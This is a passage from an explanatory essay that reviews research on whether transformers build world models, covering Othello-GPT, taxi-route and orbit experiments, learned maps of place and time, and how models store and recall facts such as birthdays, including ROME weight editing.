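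These results largely remove the worry that a powerful probe is working out the board itself, since a weighted sum cannot work out a game of Othello. The finding also holds across different networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

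### Many local rules

A person following a game updates the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it would need one layer for each move in the longest game, and it has only eight layers. It must compute the current board another way, and much of that computation seems to consist of rules about particular squares.

Singh, Wen and colleagues describe an example from earlier work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because a disc at A4 may have trapped the discs next to it. But the move may have been legal only because of a line in another direction. In that case, nothing in this row changed, and other parts of the model have to correct the mistake.

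Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, 913 of 2,048 neurons fit a short rule well. To test whether the model uses these neurons, they switched off those that respond when a particular pattern, such as a certain diagonal, makes a move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where the move depended on that pattern, compared with only 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern made it legal. So the neurons matter, but in most cases something else in the model kept the move's probability up.

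Most of the local rules that Singh and colleagues found take the squares of the board as input, in the same "mine", "yours" and "empty" coding. A rule of the form "if D1 is yours and E2 is mine" needs a representation of D1 and E2, so these rules don't count against a world model, although some take them as evidence against one. They are evidence against the idea that the model learned the short general rule in an Othello handbook, because a rule about the row from A4 to D4 doesn't cover the same pattern one row further down.

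The model also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often computes the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board. Near the end of a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder test may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still changes its predictions at this stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the model uses both the board representation and the shortcuts.

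Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. It is compatible with the error rate of 0.01 per cent because that rate counted only the most probable move. A program that drew its moves at random from the probabilities, as chatbots usually draw their words, would make illegal moves more often. Cao and colleagues also trained probes that use the hidden states to separate legal from illegal moves and to identify which kind of rule a move breaks. They have not yet tested whether the model uses that information.

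### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues raise a more serious objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They tested what a model relies on when it learns something new. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model a little further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. If it organised games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that reached the same board by different moves. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71.

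The models tended to group different boards together if they allowed the same next moves. In a related test, the researchers trained Mamba, a model with a different design, to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one, so the model had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

Vafa and colleagues show that a model trained on Othello moves does not automatically use its representation of the board when it learns another task, and they report a similar failure for planetary orbits. This is consistent with the intervention experiments, which show that the model uses the board to predict moves.

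The choice of training games also matters. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding that the model trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

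### Why next-token training produces features for later tokens

There is still a puzzle about why the model represents the whole board. Training penalises it only for its predictions of the next move, and many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by dividing the training signal, the adjustment that training makes to the weights, into parts:

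total signal = direct + pre-cached + shared

After move 20, a disc's colour might not affect which moves are legal until move 27. The model predicts move 21 from its hidden state after move 20, and the direct part of the training signal on that state comes from the penalty on this prediction. The penalty favours only information that helps predict move 21, so it does not train the model to represent the disc's colour.

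The pre-cached part comes from penalties for errors on later moves. When the model predicts move 27, it uses the hidden states from earlier moves, including the one after move 20. If that state contains useful information about the disc, the prediction improves, so training adjusts the weights to make the model compute this information in advance.

The shared part exists because the model applies the same weights at every position. Weights trained to track the disc's colour at move 26, when it matters for the next move, also operate at move 20 and tend to produce the same information there.

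Rofin and colleagues first tested this explanation on simple artificial tasks. In one, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token was most common in the first. A running count doesn't help predict the next token during the first half. The researchers removed pre-caching by stopping penalties for later predictions from adjusting earlier hidden states, and removed sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. Models with neither pre-caching nor sharing represented the count most poorly.

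For Othello, they trained a model, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the games in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the signal moved the hidden states towards the finished model's representation of each square. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means that the part helped the representation develop.

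| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are positive. The model therefore still learns these squares, but less well, and linear probes read them less accurately at every layer. This explains the finding of Vafa and colleagues. Two boards that allow the same moves differ only in squares of this kind, so the model is more likely to confuse them.

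The same explanation might account for Nanda and colleagues' finding that the board becomes harder to read late in the game. Few moves remain for which a disc could matter, so the model should do less pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues did not test this, and their account also does not explain why the model builds the board from so many local rules.

### The same board under different names

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board than in the standard game. A model trained on both games did not keep two separate sets of representations. Editing its representation of the board with a probe trained on one game changed its predictions for the other game almost as effectively as using the other game's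 own probe.

Another variant kept the rules but shuffled the names of the squares, so that "C4" might refer to the square normally called "F7". The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set as a whole, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. They could also rotate the hidden states from an ordinary game and get correct predictions for the shuffled version.

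This makes the case against surface correlations much stronger, because the two versions share the structure of the game but have completely different statistics about which name follows which. The result resembles the matching of English and German words that Søgaard relies on, although Chawla and colleagues used paired games to find the rotation for the hidden states.

### Whether the board counts as a world model

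Three members of the original Othello team later proposed a definition that researchers could test. According to Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a network contains a world model if

φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is a state of the world, such as a game in progress, and α turns it into data, the list of moves. The network's early layers, f, turn that list into hidden states, and a probe, g, reads the model of the world from them. The result has to match φ(w), a simplified description of the world such as the position on the board. Both φ and g have to be simple, since almost any network would qualify with a complicated enough probe.

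The definition of a world model also includes conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read it directly from the input. Othello-GPT meets this condition fairly clearly, since linear probes for "mine" and "yours" got at most 37 per cent of squares right on an untrained network. A world model is "emergent" only if a simple function could not read it from the output either. Different boards can allow the same moves, so a list of legal moves doesn't determine the board. A world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does, and the interventions show that Othello-GPT's does.

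The model also uses shortcuts in the late game, so its representation of the board does not fully explain its predictions. The definition allows for this, and its proponents describe Othello-GPT as combining a world model with brittle rules of thumb.

The definition is also fairly undemanding, since it requires a representation of the current state but not the ability to predict the result of an action. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also credits Othello-GPT with an internal model of the rules, though the evidence for that is weaker, given how many of the rules apply only to particular squares. Vafa and colleagues instead require the model to rely on the board when it learns new tasks. Othello-GPT has a world model by the first definition, arguably has one by the second, and mostly lacks one by the third.

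### From Othello to language and birthdays

The experiments refute the claim that a model trained on prediction can learn only surface correlations. Othello-GPT learned from symbols alone, and it represents and uses the board that determined which symbols could come next. So the way language models are trained doesn't establish the first premise of the argument for ignorance.

A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that the model still lacks any concept of a disc. The same lists of moves could describe any other activity with the same structure, and nothing in the training would distinguish that activity from Othello. That seems right, but as with the octopus, the model can still have accurate information.

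It is less clear how much of this carries over to natural language. A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas writers leave out most of what they expect readers to know. Ordinary text also resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people write for a purpose and don't try out every permitted sentence. The board recovered from the model trained on championship games was much less accurate, with 9.4 per cent of squares wrong at its best layer. Language models train on far more data, which may or may not make up for the difference.

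Rofin and colleagues found signs of the same process in a small model trained on children's stories. Without pre-caching, the model's average penalty rose from 2.53 to 3.29, although it learned simple grammar about equally well. Predicting a story seems to require preparing information for later words, but this doesn't show that the information is a model of the story's events.

The result applies least to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A model that has learned the rules of Othello from some games can work out the board position in a new game, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from any rule.

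## Taxi routes and planetary orbits predicted without the right model

The Othello model predicted well and used a representation of the board. Two other experiments, one on taxi routes and one on planetary orbits, offer better evidence for the correlational view, because in both a model made almost perfect predictions but still seemed to have an incorrect representation of what it was predicting. Researchers have since re-examined both experiments, and the results now look more mixed.

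### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N", "NW" or "E". The models never received a map. One learned from the shortest routes between intersections, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

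All three models predicted a legal next move nearly 100 per cent of the time. For pairs of intersections not in the training data, 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, as if roadworks had forced a diversion. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 69 per cent, or to 66 per cent if the replacement was always the legal move that the model rated least probable. The training routes average about 38 moves, so only about a third of routes would have included a diversion, and most of those must have failed.

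The random-walk model did much better. Its routes were still valid 74 per cent of the time when random legal moves replaced three-quarters of its own. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves can follow both. But the random-walk model scored only 0.50 out of 1 on a measure of whether it treated such routes alike, and the shortest-path model scored 0.10.

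The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections, and an algorithm added a false street wherever it could not fit a route to the real ones. The resulting map includes streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers randomly altered moves in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

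Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes the model as "hallucinating" impossible routes when streets were closed, but the researchers closed no streets. It also presents the strange map as a picture of the model's internal state, but the researchers drew it from the model's output.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the hidden states of the same models. For the random-walk model, they computed an average hidden state for each intersection, then matched each hidden state on new routes to the closest average. This method identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

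They also edited the model's hidden state when the taxi was one move from its destination, shifting it towards a different intersection, from which another move would reach the destination. The model chose that other move in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of cases when the edit used random intersections. In another test, they inserted an intersection into the hidden state and gave the model a move. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most.

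So the model behind the famous map of impossible streets had a fairly accurate map inside it. It made errors when it lost track of the taxi's location. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its hidden state, so their representations overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This is most likely when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 5.4 per cent of positions in the researchers' version of the map test, but only 0.1 per cent in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

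This may also explain why adding random errors to correct routes did not produce an equally strange map, since a model that mistakes one intersection for another doesn't make errors at random.

The two models trained on shortest routes are a different matter:

| Training routes | Valid routes without diversions | Valid routes with 1% of moves diverted to the least probable legal move | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy |
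|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 12.7% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 96% | 64% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

The original study reported that a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection 91 per cent of the time in the shortest-path model. That figure is an average over positions, so busy intersections count many times, which may explain part of the difference.

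The taxi experiment therefore still supports the correlational view, but through the shortest-path model rather than the one that made the experiment famous. The shortest-path model is excellent at the task it was trained on but represents the street map poorly. This is probably because its training data contain only shortest routes, which include no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The Othello models showed the same pattern, since those trained on random games represented the board more accurately than those trained on championship games.

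### Teaching an orbit model a new task

A wrong model can still make good predictions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which predicted what observers saw but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to Earth as at other times.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer would do better. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws, wrote each one as a list of positions at regular intervals, and trained a model to predict the next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Repeating a planet's last position is also fairly accurate over one step, but the model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

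In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together form the state. To find out whether the model relies on this state, Vafa and colleagues used the inductive bias probe, the general form of their test with random labels for Othello boards. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its examples would allow many. Unlike the probes that read hidden states, this one looks only at what a model does after further training:

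1. The researchers choose a world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. They invent many small tasks in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits, they used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. They train a separate copy of the model a little further on each task.
4. Each copy predicts the outputs for new inputs.
5. The researchers check whether the copies treat inputs alike when their states are alike, and differently when their states differ.

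If there are only finitely many states and the outputs are 0 or 1, two scores summarise the last step:

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here m(x) is a copy's prediction for x, and the first score is the consistency measure from the Othello test. A model that gives every input the same answer gets 1 on the first score and 0 on the second, so both are needed. Because orbits vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues instead compared the similarity among the model's predictions with the similarity among those of an "oracle", a simple program that receives the true state. The model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

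They then tested it on gravity itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on the correct forces for 1 per cent of the observations from our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of systems, the program found

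F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which would make gravity equally strong at every distance. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. An oracle with access to the true state learned from the same examples, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. So the examples were sufficient, and the fault lay in how the model generalised from them.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although such models can easily state Newton's law. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models had to infer this.

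### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

A model that fails to learn Newton's law may still have learned something about orbits, since Kepler predicted them very well from ellipses alone. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated what orbit models learn instead of the force, and why.

They found that one cause was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. Tokens start out with random representations, so at first interval 3,500 is no more similar to interval 3,501 than to interval 12, and the model has to learn which intervals are neighbours. In the model Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could hardly compute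 the distances that gravity depends on.

Liu and colleagues measured how this problem grows in a simpler task with waves:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the shortfall in R² by about 2.5, and doubling the training data divides it by about 2.2. Finer intervals record each position more exactly but make it harder for the model to learn where the positions are.

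The researchers avoided the problem by giving new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this caused another one. Each predicted position became input for the next prediction, so small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers largely solved this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the models learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

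These models' representations depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With a window of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With a window of two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

The short window has this effect because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from its current position. If the time step Δt is small, the next position is approximately

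r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms repeat the last step in a straight line. The third, which contains the acceleration due to gravity, a(t), bends the path towards the sun. A model can predict the next position from the last two by computing the force, but not by continuing a curve, because many ellipses around the sun pass through any two points. With 100 positions, it can work out the ellipse and follow it without computing a force.

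The model with the long window also predicted better, because it was less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the model that uses Kepler's ellipses over the one that uses Newton's force. The difference should matter if, say, a spacecraft briefly fires its engine. Most of the 100 positions in the long window would then come from the old orbit and mislead the Kepler model, while the Newton model would soon need only positions from the new orbit. The taxi model trained on shortest routes had a similar weakness when a diversion took it off its usual path.

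Liu and colleagues show that a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent force, but in an easier setting than the original study's. All their planets orbit a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depends on position alone. They also probed the model without intervening on it, so their evidence doesn't show that the model uses force to make its predictions.

### Different designs, different representations

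Teoh and colleagues offer a more general reason why good prediction may not produce a good world model. A transformer can look back at any earlier token within its window, so it has little need to summarise the past. A hidden state b is a complete summary if

P(future tokens | b) = P(future tokens | all tokens so far)

Predicting the next token does not guarantee this. Teoh and colleagues therefore add a second task to training, in which the model must predict its next hidden state from its current one and the next token. For a taxi, this means working out the next intersection from the current one and a move, which is the information a street map contains.

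Beckmann and colleagues compared two small models trained on random walks, only one of which was also trained on this additional task. A probe recovered the correct next intersection for 94.8 per cent of moves in that model and 81.9 per cent in the other. But the routes hardly improved, with 97.3 per cent free of illegal moves in the model with the additional task and 96.7 per cent in the one without it.

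Recurrent networks, an older design, have to pass a summary from each token to the next. Vafa and colleagues tested models on a walker that moves along a line of five positions. One recurrent network did better than a transformer, scoring 0.78 to 0.48 for respecting state, as Teoh and colleagues' argument would suggest.

By contrast, transformers in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) learned to track a walker's position on a grid. In the simplest task, the walker takes 20 random steps and must end where it started. The transformers predicted its moves as well as possible. Their first layer represented each move as a direction and averaged all moves so far, which gives the walker's position divided by the number of steps. In another version, obstacles left the walker with the same choice of moves on three different squares. The transformer still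 represented these squares differently, although predicting the next move did not require it. Recurrent networks predicted equally well and also encoded the position, but mixed it with other information.

Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show what a model represents. What it represents depends on the training data, how they are presented, the length of the model's window and its architecture, and neither architecture gives the clearer map in every task. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, quoted in Communications of the ACM, thinks language models contain partial world models that work alongside shallower rules of thumb. The taxi and orbit results fit this description better than the view that models have complete world models or the view that they learn only correlations.

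### Places and dates in a model trained on text

All these models learned from artificial sequences. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through it and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden states. For the largest version of the model, the probes had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes for the year historical figures died had an R² of 0.84.

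The probe might have supplied some of this geography itself, because if the model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could learn where each country lies and still do well. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. The average error for the missing country more than doubled, from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probes still tended to get the country's direction right, though not its exact location, so the model seems to represent some geography itself. Gurnee and Tegmark also held the activity of a single neuron in the smallest version of the model at a set value, which changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film and book.

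Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the idea that language models learn only superficial statistics. But Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that fairly superficial statistics can produce such maps. They assume that how often two words occur together depends on the distance between the times or places they stand for:

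P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and C is a function of the distance. A simple model that learns only from such pairs provably arranges the months in a circle and the years along a curve. A linear probe can then read dates from the arrangement. The same shapes appear in word representations trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. The months still form a circle when the data on how often months occur together is removed, because many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August".

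A model that learned only from which words go together may therefore represent more than those correlations. The finding also makes a linear map weaker evidence of a world model, since a simple list of word representations can contain such a map too. Interventions such as the one on the time neuron are more informative.

### Why no world model supplies a birthday

A timeline like Llama-2's is too coarse for birthdays. With an R² of 0.835, the typical error is about 41 per cent of the standard deviation of the dates, since √(1 − 0.835) ≈ 0.41, and the people in the sample died over a period of 3,000 years. Even a more precise timeline could give a birthday only if someone had already entered it, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact. By contrast, someone with a complete street map can plan a route that nobody has driven, and someone with Newton's law can calculate the orbit of a newly discovered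 planet.

A world model can still rule out some answers. A language model that represents the calendar will avoid 30 February, and one with a good timeline will not say that a living computer scientist was born in 1850. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday all pass such checks. A better world model can therefore make a false birthday more plausible without making a correct one much more likely.

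The taxi and orbit experiments are more relevant to errors of reasoning, where the answer follows from information the model has or could work out. The random-walk model went wrong because it lost track of its position on a good map, and a chatbot may similarly lose track of a long calculation whose rules it represents correctly. Better training data or a different design could reduce such errors.

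## Invented biographies and how a birthday is stored in the weights

If a model reliably gives someone's birthday without a web search, the date must be somewhere in its weights. The model might have stored a sentence that contains the date, or it might have linked the date to the person. Real people make a poor test of this, because the training data may include a web page with the same question and its answer.

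### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. A program gave each person a unique name and six facts: a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and the city where they worked. Each birth date combined one of 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits of information. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and says that she grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

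Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. If Anya is in the tested half, a correct answer about her has to come from her biography.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions. Larger models and more training didn't solve this, even when a model read each biography 1,350 times. More varied biographies did:

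| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, facts in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

These are averages over all six facts. Birth dates were an exception, with 33 per cent correct even when each person had only one biography, with the facts in a fixed order. In those biographies, the date always came straight after the name.

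Lack of space doesn't explain the failures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later paper in the same series, estimates that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, Anya's birth date would take up only eight weights, and even the small models had more than 100 million.

But a model can learn to answer questions about a person whose own biography isn't varied. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and trained the model only on questions about them. Its accuracy on people with a single biography, its sentences in random order, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Including questions about half of the people in pre-training also helped. The model then answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half correctly, even when everyone had only one biography.

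### Where the model keeps the date

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in a biography each fact first becomes readable from the model's hidden states. With one biography in a fixed order, a probe for Anya's employer would be right only about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before "Meta", where its accuracy would jump to almost 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked the employer to the text before it, including the birth date and university, rather than to Anya, so a question that gives only her name leaves out most of what the model needs to recall the employer.

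This test says little about birth dates in a fixed order, because the date comes first anyway. The random orders are more informative. With one biography per person, a probe placed just before the first fact identified the birth month 26 per cent of the time. If the model could supply the month only when the date happened to come first, and the probe otherwise guessed, we would expect about 24 per cent:

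1/6 + 5/6 × 8.3% ≈ 24%

With five varied biographies in random order, the probe was right 100 per cent of the time. By then, the model had linked the month to the name.

In another test, researchers gave the model only a person's name and used a probe to read facts about that person from its hidden states. The probe's accuracy closely matched how well the model could learn to answer questions. This doesn't prove that the model uses those states to answer, but experiments on larger models have examined that directly.

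### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention brings information to a token from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's hidden state:

new state = old state + attention + feed-forward

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, switched off parts of this computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights. They used about 1,200 statements per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They found that recall typically has three steps:

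1. The early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of the last token in its name. For "Iron Man", the words this state most favours include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Most of this information comes from the feed-forward networks. Switching off the early ones in GPT-2 removed about 88 per cent of the related words, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention.
2. Information from the rest of the sentence, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token and indicates what kind of answer is needed. Blocking this lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent.
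3. In the middle and upper layers, attention from the last token to the name picks out the answer. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent.

In the last step, attention selects the answer. In GPT-2, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words favoured by the name's hidden state, but attention moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in 68 per cent of the statements, so models can also reach answers in other ways.

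A model would complete "Anya Briar Forger was born on" roughly as follows. Many people in the data are called Anya or Forger, so the model first has to combine the parts of her name at "Forger". The feed-forward networks then add what the weights link to that combination, such as October, Princeton and Meta. Meanwhile, the hidden state at the last token encodes, from "born on", that a date should follow, not a place. Attention picks out "October" from the hidden state at "Forger", and the model writes it. The model then repeats the process for the day and the year, with "October" now part of the text.

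If the model had read only one fixed biography, the same process would fail for her employer, because the hidden state at "Forger" would contain little or nothing about Meta.

These steps happen in different parts of the network depending on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feed-forward networks matter most in GPT-type models, while models based on Qwen rely more on attention.

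### Questions about the date

Someone who knows that Anya was born in October can easily say whether that is an even-numbered month. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested questions like this on a model that could give almost everyone's birth date. They trained it further on examples of each type of question, then asked about other people. The model either answered at once or first wrote down the month or months involved.

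| Question | People in training examples | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the month first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Was she born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was her birth month later in the year than his? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% |
| Was her birth month later in the year than his? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |

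Sorting twelve months into odd and even should take far fewer than 10,000 examples to learn. When the model wrote the month before answering, it made few mistakes apart from getting the month wrong. With 10,000 people in the training examples, it wrote the right month 91 per cent of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would score 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5 per cent, close to the actual 94.2 per cent.

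A model that correctly answered "October 2, 1996" might still fail when asked only for the year, because in training the year had always followed the month and day.

The findings of Geva and colleagues suggest a reason. If the month reaches the last token only in the upper layers, few layers remain to process it. Once the model writes the month down, it becomes part of the input, so the model can use it from the first layer onwards.

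Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It correctly gave the birth dates of people on Wikipedia 99 per cent of the time, but when asked which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was older, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time. Newer models that reason in writing before they answer should largely avoid this problem, though a model still can't use a date it has memorized as directly as one written in the text it is reading.

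### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If a model has linked a fact to a subject, changing that link should change what it writes about the subject in many contexts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by editing the weights.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first examined which hidden states matter most when GPT-2 recalls a fact. The researchers gave the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and saved its hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the name, which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then kept the noise but restored one saved hidden state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last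 token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from feed-forward networks in the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated part of a feed-forward network as a lookup table. Its weights, W, turn a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which holds what the model recalls about it:

Wk = v

To move the Eiffel Tower, they took the key k\* for the tower and found a value v\* that makes the model predict "Rome". They then changed the weights to

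Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here Λ is chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. C describes which keys usually occur, and including it minimizes the change's effect on other facts. This method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

The edited model also used the new location in other contexts. On their project page, Meng and colleagues show that it treated the tower as being in Rome in text about travelling there from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sights.

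They then made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100 per cent of cases for the original wording and 96.4 per cent for paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary further training on the false statement reduced this figure to 40.4 per cent.

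These results would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised sentences about the tower. But edits also led to new errors. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit included nothing about vaccines, so the model had filled in a detail that suited a famous medical researcher.

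### Does an edit show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence that the middle feed-forward networks store facts. If so, an edit should work best in the layers where restoring hidden states has the greatest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no correlation between the restoration effect and the success of an edit. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the restoration results explained only another 0.1 per cent.

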